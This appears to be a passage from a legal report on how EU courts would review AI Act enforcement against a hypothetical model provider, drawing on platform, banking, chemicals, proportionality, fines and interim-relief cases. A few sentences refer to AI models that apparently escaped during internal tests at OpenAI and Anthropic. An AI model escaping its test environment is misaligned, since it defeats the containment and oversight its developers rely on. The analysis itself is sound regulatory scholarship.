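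An AI provider could face the same argument if it described the same weakness in successive Model Reports. The argument would be harder to make about a biological attack, because years may pass without one even if the provider's safeguards are poor.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one of them, X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it judged the controls adequate.

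Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". That seems right, because Article 34 expressly covers a service's related systems. The Commission's investigation is still open. AI providers may have a similar argument with the Commission about models that escape during internal tests, but they have a better defence than X because the AI Act exempts research activities.

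### No court ruling on a platform's assessment yet

No EU court has ruled on whether the Commission was right to reject a platform's risk assessment, but TikTok may eventually bring such a case. In February 2026 the company called the Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations can lead users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

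The DSA cases that have reached the courts concern other questions. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) shows that X.AI Holdings is asking the court to annul a Commission decision and the fines it imposed. The timing suggests that this is the X transparency decision. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has also appealed against a General Court judgment involving Amazon, arguing that the judges should not have let the company challenge certain provisions of the DSA itself.

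The platform cases so far show how the Commission behaves, but not yet what the courts will accept. They are still useful because the AI Office and the officials who enforce the DSA belong to the same Commission department. Halden should therefore expect the Commission to attack the quality of its assessment first, which avoids the hardest question of how much hacking risk the public should accept.

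Three differences would make the Temu approach harder to repeat:

- EU law sets safety limits for chargers and toys, so a laboratory can show that a product is illegal. No law says how many hacking tasks a model may solve.
- Under the DSA, the Commission can make a platform redo its assessment. Its power to order compliance under the AI Act leaves out Article 55, so it may not be able to make Halden do the same.
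- The Commission took almost 19 months to get from opening the Temu case to a decision, and Temu's interim assessment isn't due until about February 2027. AI companies often release several new models in that time.

### A French bank and its savings accounts

Banks in the EU must calculate for themselves how much capital they need to cover their risks. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and reviews their calculations. It can demand more capital if it finds that a bank's arrangements and existing capital do not ensure that it manages and covers its risks soundly. The ECB does not have to show that the bank has broken a rule.

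The most useful court ruling for AI is *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), although the situation was slightly different because a bank had asked for an exemption. The case concerned the leverage ratio, which is a bank's core capital divided by its total exposures, roughly everything it has lent or invested. By design, the ratio doesn't depend on how safe those exposures are. A bank with €4 billion of core capital and €100 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4%. If the supervisor lets it leave out €20 billion of very safe exposures, the ratio rises to 5%.

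Many French savers have accounts such as the Livret A, which the state guarantees. Banks must pass part of the money to the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. EU law allowed supervisors to exempt such sums from the leverage ratio, and several French banks applied for the exemption.

The ECB refused in 2016. It was worried about the delay between a bank repaying its savers and recovering the money from the Caisse. If many savers withdrew at once, the bank might have to sell other assets quickly and at a loss. In July 2018 the General Court annulled the refusals, partly because the ECB had not looked closely enough at how these savings accounts work.

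The ECB examined the question again and, in May 2019, let the rest of the Crédit agricole group leave out all of the money but let its subsidiary Crédit lyonnais leave out only 66%. Crédit lyonnais sued and won in the General Court in April 2021. The judges did not accept the ECB's view of how likely savers were to withdraw these state-guaranteed savings suddenly in a crisis.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in May 2023. It held that the General Court had replaced the ECB's risk assessment with its own, without showing that the ECB's was manifestly wrong. It also dismissed the bank's original claim, so the ECB's decision stood.

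The ECB therefore lost when it had not properly examined the accounts, but won when it had examined them and the judges only disagreed with its forecast. Similarly, in the titanium dioxide cases, the judges could fault a committee for overlooking something but could not replace its calculation with their own. The Court of Justice also repeated the *Tetra Laval* test in *Crédit lyonnais*, so the ECB still needed reliable evidence even though the judges were restrained in reviewing its forecast.

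The ruling weakens Halden's case on how much effort attackers would make. Past events are only a partial guide to that, as they are to how savers behave in a crisis, because both involve people in unusual circumstances. If the Commission considered Halden's evidence and explained why it expected more determined attackers, the General Court probably couldn't prefer Halden's forecast just because it found that forecast more convincing.

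The comparison calls for caution. Crédit lyonnais wanted an exception to a general rule, and the legislation provided only that the supervisor "may" grant one. Halden needs no permission to sell its model, and the Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern to order mitigation. A court could reasonably expect more of an authority that intervenes on its own initiative than of one that turns down a request. The ECB also has long experience of bank runs, while the AI Office has been evaluating models for only a short time.

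### How chemical companies calculate their own safety

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, resembles the AI Act in how products come to market. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA checks that the registration is complete but does not approve the substance as safe. At 10 tonnes or more a year, the company must also assess the substance's risks and explain in a chemical safety report how it controls them.

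REACH gives companies a calculation for this, which the AI Act and the Code do not. The company estimates how much of the substance people will be exposed to and divides that by the level below which it expects no harm:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ no-effect level for people

If the ratio is above 1, the company has not shown that it controls the risk adequately.

The no-effect level has a safety margin built in. Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. ECHA's guidance suggests default factors of 4 for the difference in body size between rats and people, 2.5 for other differences between the species, and 10 for differences among people. Their product is 100, so the no-effect level for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If people take in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio of intake to the no-effect level is 0.2 and the substance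 passes.

A company may use other factors if it can justify them. That makes disagreements easier to handle, because an official who sees a factor of 20 can ask why it isn't 100. There is no published figure to compare with Halden's margin of 10 percentage points. The AI Office could publish default margins without deciding how much risk is acceptable, and companies could depart from them for good reasons.

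### What the chemicals agency can demand

ECHA can challenge a registration in two main ways. In a compliance check, it looks for required information that is missing or inadequate. In a substance evaluation, a member state's authority examines whether the substance could be dangerous, and ECHA can then ask for tests beyond the standard ones. To justify such a request, the agency must show:

1. that the substance poses a potential risk to health or the environment;
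2. that this risk needs clarifying;
3. that the tests have a realistic possibility of leading to better control of the risk.

The company can comment on the draft decision. The member states' representatives must then agree to it unanimously, or the matter goes to the Commission.

Under REACH, a potential risk is enough to justify more tests on a substance, but not to ban it. A restriction generally requires an "unacceptable risk", and the Commission decides after ECHA's scientific committees give their opinions. REACH therefore requires more evidence as the consequences for the company become more serious. The AI Act's wording is less consistent in this respect, since its clause on withdrawing a model does not mention any level of concern.

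The AI Office could also sensibly adopt the third condition, although nothing in the AI Act requires it. Before asking for deep access to Halden's model, the Office would have to explain which decision the results might change. A test that could not affect what the Commission did next would be hard to justify as "strictly necessary".

### A board that looks for any error

A company that disagrees with ECHA's demand can go to the agency's Board of Appeal before going to court. The Board has a chair and two other members, who between them have legal and technical qualifications. It is part of ECHA, but its members decide independently. An appeal suspends the agency's decision, and the Board can either make a new decision itself or send the case back to the agency.

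In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA* (2019), the General Court explained how strictly the Board must review ECHA's decisions. BASF Grenzach had registered triclosan, an antibacterial substance used in products such as toothpaste. In September 2014, ECHA demanded more tests, including studies of brain development in rats, sexual development in fish and how long the substance lasts in water. The Board rejected part of the company's appeal in December 2016. BASF Grenzach then challenged the Board's decision in the General Court, arguing that the Board should have examined the evidence afresh.

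The General Court dismissed the claim. The Board only has to address the arguments that the company raises, so it does not have to repeat the whole evaluation. However, it cannot look only for manifest errors. Because its members have scientific as well as legal expertise, it must decide whether those arguments show that ECHA made a mistake. The court itself looks only for manifest errors when it reviews the scientific side of the Board's decision.

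The Board reviews only the parts of a decision that the appellant challenges, but corrects any mistake in them. On the same day, in *Germany v ECHA*, the General Court also rejected Germany's argument that the Board could not review the substance of such decisions.

The Court of Justice confirmed this approach for another EU agency in 2023, when it upheld a General Court ruling in the case of Aquind, a company planning an electricity cable between England and France. Aquind had asked the French and British energy regulators for an exemption. They could not agree, so they referred the request to the EU's agency for energy regulators, which refused it. The agency's board of appeal checked the refusal only for manifest errors. The General Court held that this was not enough, partly because the court's own review would also be limited, so the company would never get a full review.

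### What the AI Act lacks

The AI Act has no board of appeal for model providers. The European Artificial Intelligence Board advises and coordinates, and the Scientific Panel helps the Commission, but Halden cannot appeal to either. The General Court would be the first independent body to consider its case.

This could decide the dispute over the AI Office's test. Suppose the office tried somewhat harder to draw out the model's abilities than any known attacker has, but not so much harder that its choice was implausible. A board of AI experts could find that this choice was wrong, but the General Court could not, as long as the office had considered the evidence and explained its choice.

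The lack of a board of appeal probably won't make the court's review stricter unless the legislator changes the system. Halden could use the *Aquind* ruling to argue that someone must review the technical questions fully and that, without a board, the court must do it. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy, gives this argument some support. But the General Court was objecting to two limited reviews in a row, and Halden would face only one. The banking case also weakens the argument. The opinions of the ECB's Administrative Board of Review do not bind the ECB, yet the Court of Justice still told the General Court to respect the ECB's forecast.

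A board would have disadvantages too. More than two years passed between ECHA's demand for triclosan tests and the Board's decision, and in that time an AI model could become obsolete or cause serious harm. A board for AI would also need members who know the most advanced models well but don't depend on the companies that make them. The AI Office already has difficulty finding such people when it chooses evaluators.

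### The disputes compared

The table includes the AI Act for comparison. Its entry for the court's test is an inference from the other fields.

| Field and dispute | Who assesses first | Regulator's test | Court's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms: Temu | The platform | Whether the assessment was diligent and the mitigation reasonable, proportionate and effective | No ruling yet | €200 million fine for the assessment; findings on mitigation still preliminary |
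| Platforms: Meta | The platform | The same | No ruling yet | Preliminary findings on both the assessment and mitigation |
| Banks: Crédit lyonnais | The bank, which applies for an exemption | Whether the exposures are safe enough to leave out, a matter on which the ECB has discretion | Manifest error, with a check that the evidence is reliable and supports the conclusion | The ECB won on appeal |
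| Chemicals: BASF Grenzach | The company that registers the substance | Whether there is a potential risk that needs clarifying, and whether tests could realistically lead to better control | Board of Appeal: any error the company raises. General Court: manifest error on scientific questions | ECHA won |
| AI models: none decided | The provider | For mitigation, a "serious and substantiated concern"; for mitigation and withdrawal, "necessary and appropriate" | Probably manifest error, with a check on the evidence | No ruling yet |

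## Whether the remedy fits the risk, and what changes when it is a fine

The Commission could be right that Halden's model is dangerous and still lose in court because it ordered more than the risk justified. Article 93 allows only "necessary and appropriate" measures, and even without those words the Commission would have to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A fine raises further problems because it punishes Halden for what it has done, as well as protecting people from what the model might do next.

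### The steps of proportionality

Suppose a town closes a road to stop drivers speeding past a school. A court applying EU law would ask whether the closure helps at all, whether speed bumps or another less drastic measure would work as well, and whether the extra safety is worth the detours.

The usual wording of these steps comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). In 1988 the Council had banned the use of five hormones in livestock farming. The animal health industry argued that the ban failed every step, because it was unworkable and would create a dangerous black market, because information and advice would be enough to calm consumers, and because companies would lose too much money.

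The Court rejected all three arguments. It held that the legislature had political responsibility for farm policy, so judges could overturn the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". In its view, allowing some of the hormones would not obviously prevent a black market, and the Council was entitled to think that labels and advice would not remove the trade barriers between countries with different rules. The aims were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders". The Court did not investigate the industry's evidence that the hormones were safe, because it was enough that national authorities disagreed.

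This test is very easy for an authority to pass. The Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality* reports that critics have complained since the 1990s that the Court neglects the last step, weighing a measure's disadvantages against its benefits, and so protects individual rights too little.

### An order against one company

If the Court applied the hormone test to Halden, it would uphold almost any order. But political responsibility is a weaker reason for leniency in Halden's case, because the Commission would be applying an existing law to one company, whereas the Council was making law for every farm in the Community. The Commission does still have some choice about what to order.

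Judges upheld the Commission's emergency ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis, according to Lexploria, but struck down its flat-rate charge on imported preserved mushrooms, in a case reproduced by the legal database BAILII. The Commission had based the charge on the cost of top-grade mushrooms, so importers of cheaper ones paid far too much. The beef ban was urgent and people's lives were at stake, whereas the mushroom charge protected growers' incomes and the Commission could have set different rates for different grades.

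Neither measure targeted a single company, so the cases don't settle what would happen to Halden. The General Court would probably give the Commission some leeway in predicting how well each possible measure would work, since that is a technical forecast. But Feshti and Golemi write that the Commission should choose the least restrictive of several equally suitable measures. If Halden had proposed a milder measure, the Commission would at least have to explain why it wouldn't be enough.

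### Safeguards, restrictions and withdrawal

The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as taking back or disabling a system that users already have. It doesn't define either word for models, but the same distinction presumably applies. If a model runs on Halden's own servers, a recall would mean switching it off for existing customers.

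Suppose Halden's model would cause €200 million of extra hacking damage in the EU each year if nobody intervened, and the Commission had three options. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Damage prevented each year | Yearly cost to Halden and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts and block hacking requests | €120 million (60%) | €10 million |
| Offer hacking abilities only to vetted customers | €170 million (85%) | €40 million |
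| Withdraw and recall the model in the EU | €180 million (90%) | €500 million |

The necessity step compares only measures that achieve the Commission's aim. If the Commission wants to prevent at least 80% of the damage, monitoring is not enough. It must then choose vetting over withdrawal because vetting costs less. If it wants to prevent 90%, only withdrawal is enough, and the necessity step no longer helps Halden. Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk therefore largely decides which remedy is necessary.

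Halden would then have to rely on weighing costs against benefits. Withdrawal would prevent €10 million more damage than vetting but cost €460 million more. That looks disproportionate if the damage is card fraud, but much less clearly so if it includes deaths in hospitals, since judges don't put a price on lives and have accepted heavy financial losses to protect public health.

Lost benefits matter most when they also concern safety. Suppose security teams use Halden's model to prevent €30 million of attacks a year, and could keep using it under a vetting scheme. Withdrawal would then prevent only €150 million of damage overall, less than vetting would. Halden could argue that vetting, the milder measure, also prevents more damage, which is a far stronger argument than pointing to its own lost sales.

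The 90% estimate is also high, because the Commission controls only the EU market. A criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a French hospital. If half of the damage that withdrawal is meant to prevent came from such attackers, the €180 million would fall to €90 million. Vetting would do better only if Halden applied it worldwide. The Commission could argue that a mitigation order has to cover foreign users because they endanger the EU as well, but no court has ruled on that.

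Withdrawal is harder to justify for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened during testing. Taking a product off the market would not make a company's internal tests safer, but cutting the test systems off from the internet might. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. It would have to establish that before it could justify withdrawing one.

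An order should also last no longer than necessary. The Act doesn't require an end date, but setting one would make a withdrawal order easier to defend, especially if Halden could put the model back on sale after adding a specified safeguard.

The Commission has more freedom if Halden offers commitments. In *Alrosa*, a 2010 competition case, De Beers had promised to stop buying rough diamonds from the Russian producer Alrosa. Alrosa complained that a complete stop was excessive. The Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to check that the commitments met its concerns and that the companies had not offered less onerous ones that also met them. If judges applied this to AI, Halden could be bound by more than the Commission could have ordered.

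### When attackers can use another model

Halden could argue that withdrawal is pointless if a competitor sells an equally capable model. If attackers could switch in an afternoon, the withdrawal would prevent little damage and might fail at the first step. The animal health industry's similar argument about a black market failed. Halden might do better, because the AI Office could test the competitor's model on the same tasks and the court could ask for the results.

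But if the argument always worked, each of five providers could point to the other four, and the Commission could never restrict any of them. The obvious answer is to require the same safeguards from every provider whose model is equally dangerous, which would also deal with complaints about unequal treatment. The Commission may not have to act against all of them at once, but it should have a plan for those it doesn't act against first.

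A close substitute also makes withdrawal less harmful to customers, since they can switch to it too. Halden would still lose its sales, but if it argues that attackers have an equally good alternative, it can't easily argue that hospitals and security firms would be left without one.

Freely downloadable models are a bigger problem for the Commission. If one of them were as good at hacking as Halden's, attackers could use it whatever the Commission did about Halden. The Commission would then need evidence that Halden's model added to the risk, for instance because it was cheaper to run or more reliable in long attacks.

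### Weights that nobody can take back

If Halden had published its weights, a full recall would be impossible. The Commission could still order Halden to close its download page and stop releasing updates, which might slow the model's spread. However, Article 93 lets the Commission give orders only to providers, so an order to Halden would not bind a website where someone else has uploaded a copy.

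Suppose Halden sells access to the model through its own servers and plans to publish the weights six months later. An order to postpone publication would let existing customers keep using the service and leave every other remedy available. The Commission could justify this order with weaker evidence than it would need for a full withdrawal, because a delay is less of a burden and publication is irreversible. If the Commission acts only after the weights are published, even a stricter order may achieve less than the postponement would have.

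The delay would still hurt researchers who want to inspect the weights and companies that can't send confidential data to Halden's servers. The Commission should therefore set a deadline for finishing its tests.

### What the Commission can fine

Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. If Halden turned over €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. The maximum is 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 10% under competition law.

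The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the relevant rules of the Act, for ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, for disobeying a measure requested under Article 93, or for refusing access to a model. In each case it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The first fines may well be for misleading answers to the AI Office's requests for information, because a misleading answer is much easier to define than an unacceptable risk. A provider that left a known incident out of its reply, for example, could hardly claim that the rule was unclear. The requests the Office sent in August were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler reports that they were less simple than the title suggests.

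A fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. In *Louloudakis v Elliniko Dimosio*, a 2001 case about national penalties, the Court of Justice held that a penalty may not go beyond what is strictly necessary for its aim.

The Commission must also take account of commitments a provider has made in a dialogue under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A signatory to a code will expect a lower fine for this, and will often deserve one. But Article 101 doesn't say that commitments always reduce the fine, so the Commission could argue that a provider that broke its commitments deserves less credit, or none.

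Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which are usually charged for each day of delay, but the clause that gives the Commission its power to punish covers only fines. The Commission may therefore be unable to charge Halden by the day for ignoring an order.

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. Each information request, access request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. By the time of a fine, everyone may know far more about testing than Halden did in 2026. Judging Halden's care by later knowledge would be unfair, so the Commission would have to show what a competent provider should have known at the time.

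Not knowing the law is a poor defence. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, freight companies had relied on a law firm's advice that their price agreement was legal. The Court of Justice held that such advice does not protect a company from a fine if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive. The Court applied a similar standard to data protection in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). For Halden, the equivalent question would be whether it could have been unaware that its testing was inadequate.

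### Copper tubes and diabetes tests

Judges have more power over fines than over orders. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The court can therefore cut a €60 million fine to €20 million simply because it considers €20 million the right amount. If the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, however, the court can't order a vetting scheme instead, but can only annul all or part of the order and leave the Commission to decide what to do next.

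The leading cases on fines concern cartels in copper tubes. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the judgments of the General Court* (2011), the Commission fined companies in the German-based KME group €67.08 million over plumbing tubes and the Greek company Chalkor €9.16 million. Chalkor had joined only one of the cartel's three branches, and the Commission had not considered whether that made Chalkor's conduct less serious. The General Court therefore cut Chalkor's fine by 10%, to €8.25 million, but did not reduce KME's.

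Both companies appealed, arguing that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission. KME said such deference had become unacceptable because huge fines had in effect made competition law criminal. KME lost in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 8 December 2011* (2011), but the Court held that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as an excuse to avoid an "in-depth review of the law and of the facts". The General Court had repeatedly referred to that discretion but had still carried out a full review.

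In Chalkor's case, the Court of Justice explained that the Commission must prove the infringement, but the company must identify what is wrong with the decision and provide evidence for its objections. Even under full review, then, judges do not start the investigation again, and Halden could not just ask them to recalculate everything. Asking them to review the fine also carries a risk, because they can raise it. The Commission unsuccessfully asked the General Court to increase KME's fine.

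Unlimited jurisdiction covers the amount of a fine but not the finding that a company broke the law, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Galp Energia España* (2016) explains. If Halden denied any breach of Article 55, the court would examine the Commission's evidence closely but could not rewrite the case against Halden to make it stronger.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, dealt with the same problem in *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a seller of diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices and sharing markets. The Italian court that first heard the case described its review as "weak" because it could not replace the authority's technical judgment with its own.

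Although Italian law did not call the fine criminal, the human rights court held that it was criminal in nature because it was large and meant to punish and deter. An administrative authority may impose such a fine, but the company must be able to go to a court that can overturn the decision on every point of fact and law. By six votes to one, the judges found that Menarini had this opportunity, because the Italian courts could check the authority's technical assessments and replace the penalty. Judge Sajó agreed only because Italy's highest administrative court had in practice done more than its description of its own role suggested.

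Competition Policy International reports that the EU's Court of Justice later relied on *Menarini* in *Schindler*, using essentially the same reasoning to uphold the EU's system of competition fines. Van Cleynenbreugel, a legal scholar, discusses the copper judgments as a step towards comprehensive review, which is right about what the courts say they must do. But both courts accepted judgments full of deferential language because the review behind them had been thorough enough, so a company can't tell from the language alone how closely judges will review its case.

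When reviewing a fine on an AI provider, the court would probably examine the AI Office's test more closely than it would for an order, without running a new test itself. Judges would still struggle to say how much effort a real attacker would make. They would find it much easier to decide that Halden's mistake was minor and reduce the fine.

### Punishing a provider for misjudging an undefined limit

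Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bars punishment for an act that was not an offence when somebody committed it. Courts infer from this that the law must define offences clearly enough for people to know what to avoid. An AI Act fine would probably count as criminal for this purpose, as Menarini's did, because it can be very large and must be a deterrent.

A provider would argue that the Act does not define acceptable risk. If the Commission decides in 2028 that 38% is too high a score for unrestricted sale, it will have set the limit two years after Halden released its model. It may be reasonable to make Halden comply from then on, but not to punish it for failing to predict that limit.

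Menarini similarly complained that the legislator had left the competition authority to define the offence as it judged each case. The human rights court's majority did not address that point separately, and found the judicial review adequate. The precedent is of limited use against an AI provider anyway, since companies generally know that they may not fix prices.

The Commission would first answer that a law can be foreseeable even if people need expert advice to understand it. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French courts classed as medicines, which only pharmacists could sell. The legal definition of a medicine was vague, but the European Court of Human Rights held that he could have taken advice and should have known that he risked prosecution. The Court of Justice has applied the same approach to competition fines.

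This answer works better for methods than for limits. A statistician could have told Halden that 40 tasks were too few for a 10-point margin, but no expert could have predicted that the Commission would later tolerate 35% and not 38%. There were no earlier decisions to work from, whereas the manager in *Cantoni* could consult earlier French rulings.

The Commission can also point to the Code, since signatories can't claim to be surprised when the AI Office checks whether they have followed it. But the Code leaves the level of acceptable risk to the provider, which is exactly what a provider would complain about. The Code is also voluntary, so the Commission could not fine a non-signatory simply for departing from it.

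Prior dialogue helps more. If the AI Office told Halden in March that its tier was too lax and explained why, Halden could not say in September that nobody had warned it. The warning would not make the January release an offence, and officials' opinions are not law. But a clear warning followed by a formal order would remove most of the uncertainty, because Halden would know exactly what it had to do. If Halden ignored the order, the Commission could fine it for that without relying on an undefined limit.

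EU courts have rarely accepted that a fine was unforeseeable. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had organised meetings and kept records for cartels in markets where it sold nothing. It argued that it could not have known the ban on cartels covered advisers, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 2015. Halden's argument is better, because AC-Treuhand knew it was helping companies to fix prices, whereas Halden may honestly have believed that its model was safe enough.

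### An order without a fine

The same finding about a model could therefore justify an order but not a fine:

| | Order to mitigate or withdraw | Fine for breaching Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | That the measure is necessary and appropriate and, for mitigation, a serious and substantiated concern | That the provider infringed the Act |
| Fault | Not required | Intent or negligence |
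| Relevant time | When the Commission acts | When the provider made its decision |
| If the evidence leaves doubt | Precaution may still justify action | The provider should get the benefit of the doubt |
| What the court can do | Annul the order | Annul the finding, or cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The entry on doubt comes from competition law, where the presumption of innocence applies to fines. The AI Office's score of 22 out of 40 may be enough for a serious concern about Halden's model. But it is weak evidence that Halden was negligent, because Halden didn't have that result when it released the model.

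Halden's own first test is better evidence for a fine, because its margin was too small to allow even for chance variation. The Commission could argue that the test fell short of the state-of-the-art evaluation that Article 55 requires, and that Halden should have noticed. It could argue this without deciding how much hacking risk is acceptable.

After the 200-task test, that argument would no longer apply to Halden's new finding. If Halden had also given good reasons for its view of what attackers would do, a fine for reaching the wrong conclusion would be very hard to defend. The Commission might still require vetting, because the public needs protection from a dangerous model even if its provider was careful.

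The Commission could establish a new rule without punishing the first company heavily, as it did with AC-Treuhand. In 2003, it fined the consultancy only €1,000 because the case was partly new. Six years later, in another cartel case, it imposed two fines of €174,000 each.

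## Getting a dispute to court while it still matters

A case in the General Court takes about two years, so Halden could win years after it stopped selling the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA was testing in September 2026, had a successor by November. If a withdrawal order stays in force throughout the case, the Commission decides the model's commercial future, however strictly the judges later review its opinion of the risk.

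### Which acts a provider can challenge

A company that wants the General Court to strike down a Commission decision brings an action for annulment under Article 263 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). It must sue within two months of receiving the decision, and the court's rules add ten days.

An order becomes final if nobody challenges it by that deadline. If Halden ignored an order and waited for the fine, it probably could not then argue that the order had been unlawful.

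Article 263 does not allow challenges to "recommendations and opinions", and Article 93 of the AI Act only lets the Commission "request" measures. But the General Court's *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026) explains that judges look at the substance of an act, including its content, its context and the powers of the institution that issued it. A company can challenge an act if it has binding effects that clearly change the company's legal position. A request under Article 93 almost certainly meets that test, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. No court has ruled on the point, but Digestible Notes' *Review of legality*, a set of student notes, cites a 1967 case as showing that companies can challenge even a letter, in that case one that ended cement companies' temporary protection from fines.

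The Apple case also shows a limit on the right to sue. In September 2023 the Commission classified iMessage as a type of service that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest digital companies, can regulate. It investigated whether to impose the law's duties on iMessage and decided in February 2024 not to. Apple still wanted the classification annulled because it feared that others would rely on it. In July 2026 the General Court refused to consider the complaint because the classification alone imposed no duty on Apple. The right to an effective remedy did not change this, because it cannot override the treaty's conditions for suing.

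The table applies this reasoning to Halden.

| What the Commission does | Can Halden challenge it? |
|---|---|
| Says in a dialogue that Halden's tier is too lax | No |
| Requests information | Probably, because it can fine Halden for not answering |
| Orders access to the model | Almost certainly |
| Sends preliminary findings | No, Halden must wait for the final decision |
| Requests mitigation or withdrawal | Almost certainly |
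| Criticises Halden's finding but orders nothing | Probably not, even if customers leave |

The AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", but the title probably doesn't affect whether a provider can challenge them in court. In competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine, so it has nothing to challenge. The AI Act makes no such exception for simple requests.

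### How long a case takes

The General Court took an average of 18.9 months to finish a case in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). The average falls to 16.0 months if 404 nearly identical cases about the pensions of members of the European Parliament count as one.

Both averages include cases that ended early without a judgment. Halden's case would probably fall under "other direct actions", where cases that reached a judgment took 25.4 months, or 23.4 with the same correction. Competition cases took 32.5 months. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) gives an average of 16.7 months for the Court of Justice, though that covers all its cases, not just appeals.

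| Step | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Halden receives a withdrawal order | 1 February 2027 |
| Deadline for suing | Mid-April 2027 |
| General Court judgment, if Halden sues at the deadline | March 2029 |
| Court of Justice judgment, if the loser appeals | October 2030 |

Cases may get faster. In a commentary on the 2025 figures, the Court of Justice of the European Union says that the General Court has its smallest backlog since 2007 and can now deal with most cases as soon as the papers are ready. The General Court also has an expedited procedure, but it granted only 11 of the 103 requests it received between 2021 and 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used the procedure in a Digital Markets Act case and got a judgment in eight months, losing in 2024.

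Meta waited much longer for a ruling. The Commission brought Facebook Marketplace under the DMA in September 2023, and the General Court annulled that decision in June 2026 because the Commission had not justified it adequately. The Commission had dropped Marketplace from the list a year earlier, according to *EU court partially sides with Meta* (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026).

A late judgment still has some value. If the court explained what "serious and substantiated concern" means, the Commission would have to apply that meaning to Halden's next model. A €60 million fine would also still be worth recovering in 2029. The court's standard of review therefore matters a great deal for fines and for the meaning of the Act, but much less for whether a particular model stays on sale.

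### Asking a judge to suspend the order

Suing does not suspend a Commission decision. Under Article 278 of the treaty, the court can suspend it until the judgment, and Article 279 allows other temporary measures. The President of the General Court usually decides requests for either. In 2025 the court finished 39 cases on such requests and granted only one, in a dispute about a public contract. It dismissed 28, and the other ten ended without a ruling.

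The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) sets out what an applicant needs:

- A plausible case, meaning that at least one of its arguments does not look unfounded at first sight.
- Urgency, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- A favourable balance of interests, if the judge weighs the applicant's interest in a suspension against the interest in applying the decision at once.

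Halden would easily meet the first condition, because a difficult legal question without an obvious answer is enough. How strictly a court should review the AI Office's tests is such a question. The judge would not have to answer it, so this dispute would hardly affect what happens to the model in the short term.

### How Amazon lost

In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online marketplace as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. Amazon therefore had to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, showing who had paid for each one, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. It also had to offer users recommendations that did not rely on profiling. Amazon sued on 5 July and asked the next day for both duties to be suspended.

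A judge provisionally suspended the decision 22 days later. In September the President of the General Court ruled that Amazon must compile the archive but need not publish it before the judgment. The President refused to suspend the duty on recommendations because Amazon had not shown that the duty would cause serious and irreparable harm.

The Commission appealed. In March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set aside the suspension because the Commission had not had a chance to answer Amazon's submission on confidentiality. The Vice-President then made a new decision on the request for suspension.

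Amazon had a plausible case that the archive infringed its rights to privacy and to conduct a business. On urgency, it failed to show that it would permanently lose market share, because its expert had listed possibilities without assessing how likely they were. But it did establish urgency over its business secrets. Money can normally make up for a financial loss, but nobody could find out who had read the archive or calculate what that had cost Amazon.

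Amazon still lost on the balance of interests, for four main reasons:

- Winning the main case would still help it. The archive needed constant updating, so Amazon could take it down and keep its later campaigns secret.
- The archive did not threaten Amazon's survival or long-term development. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue.
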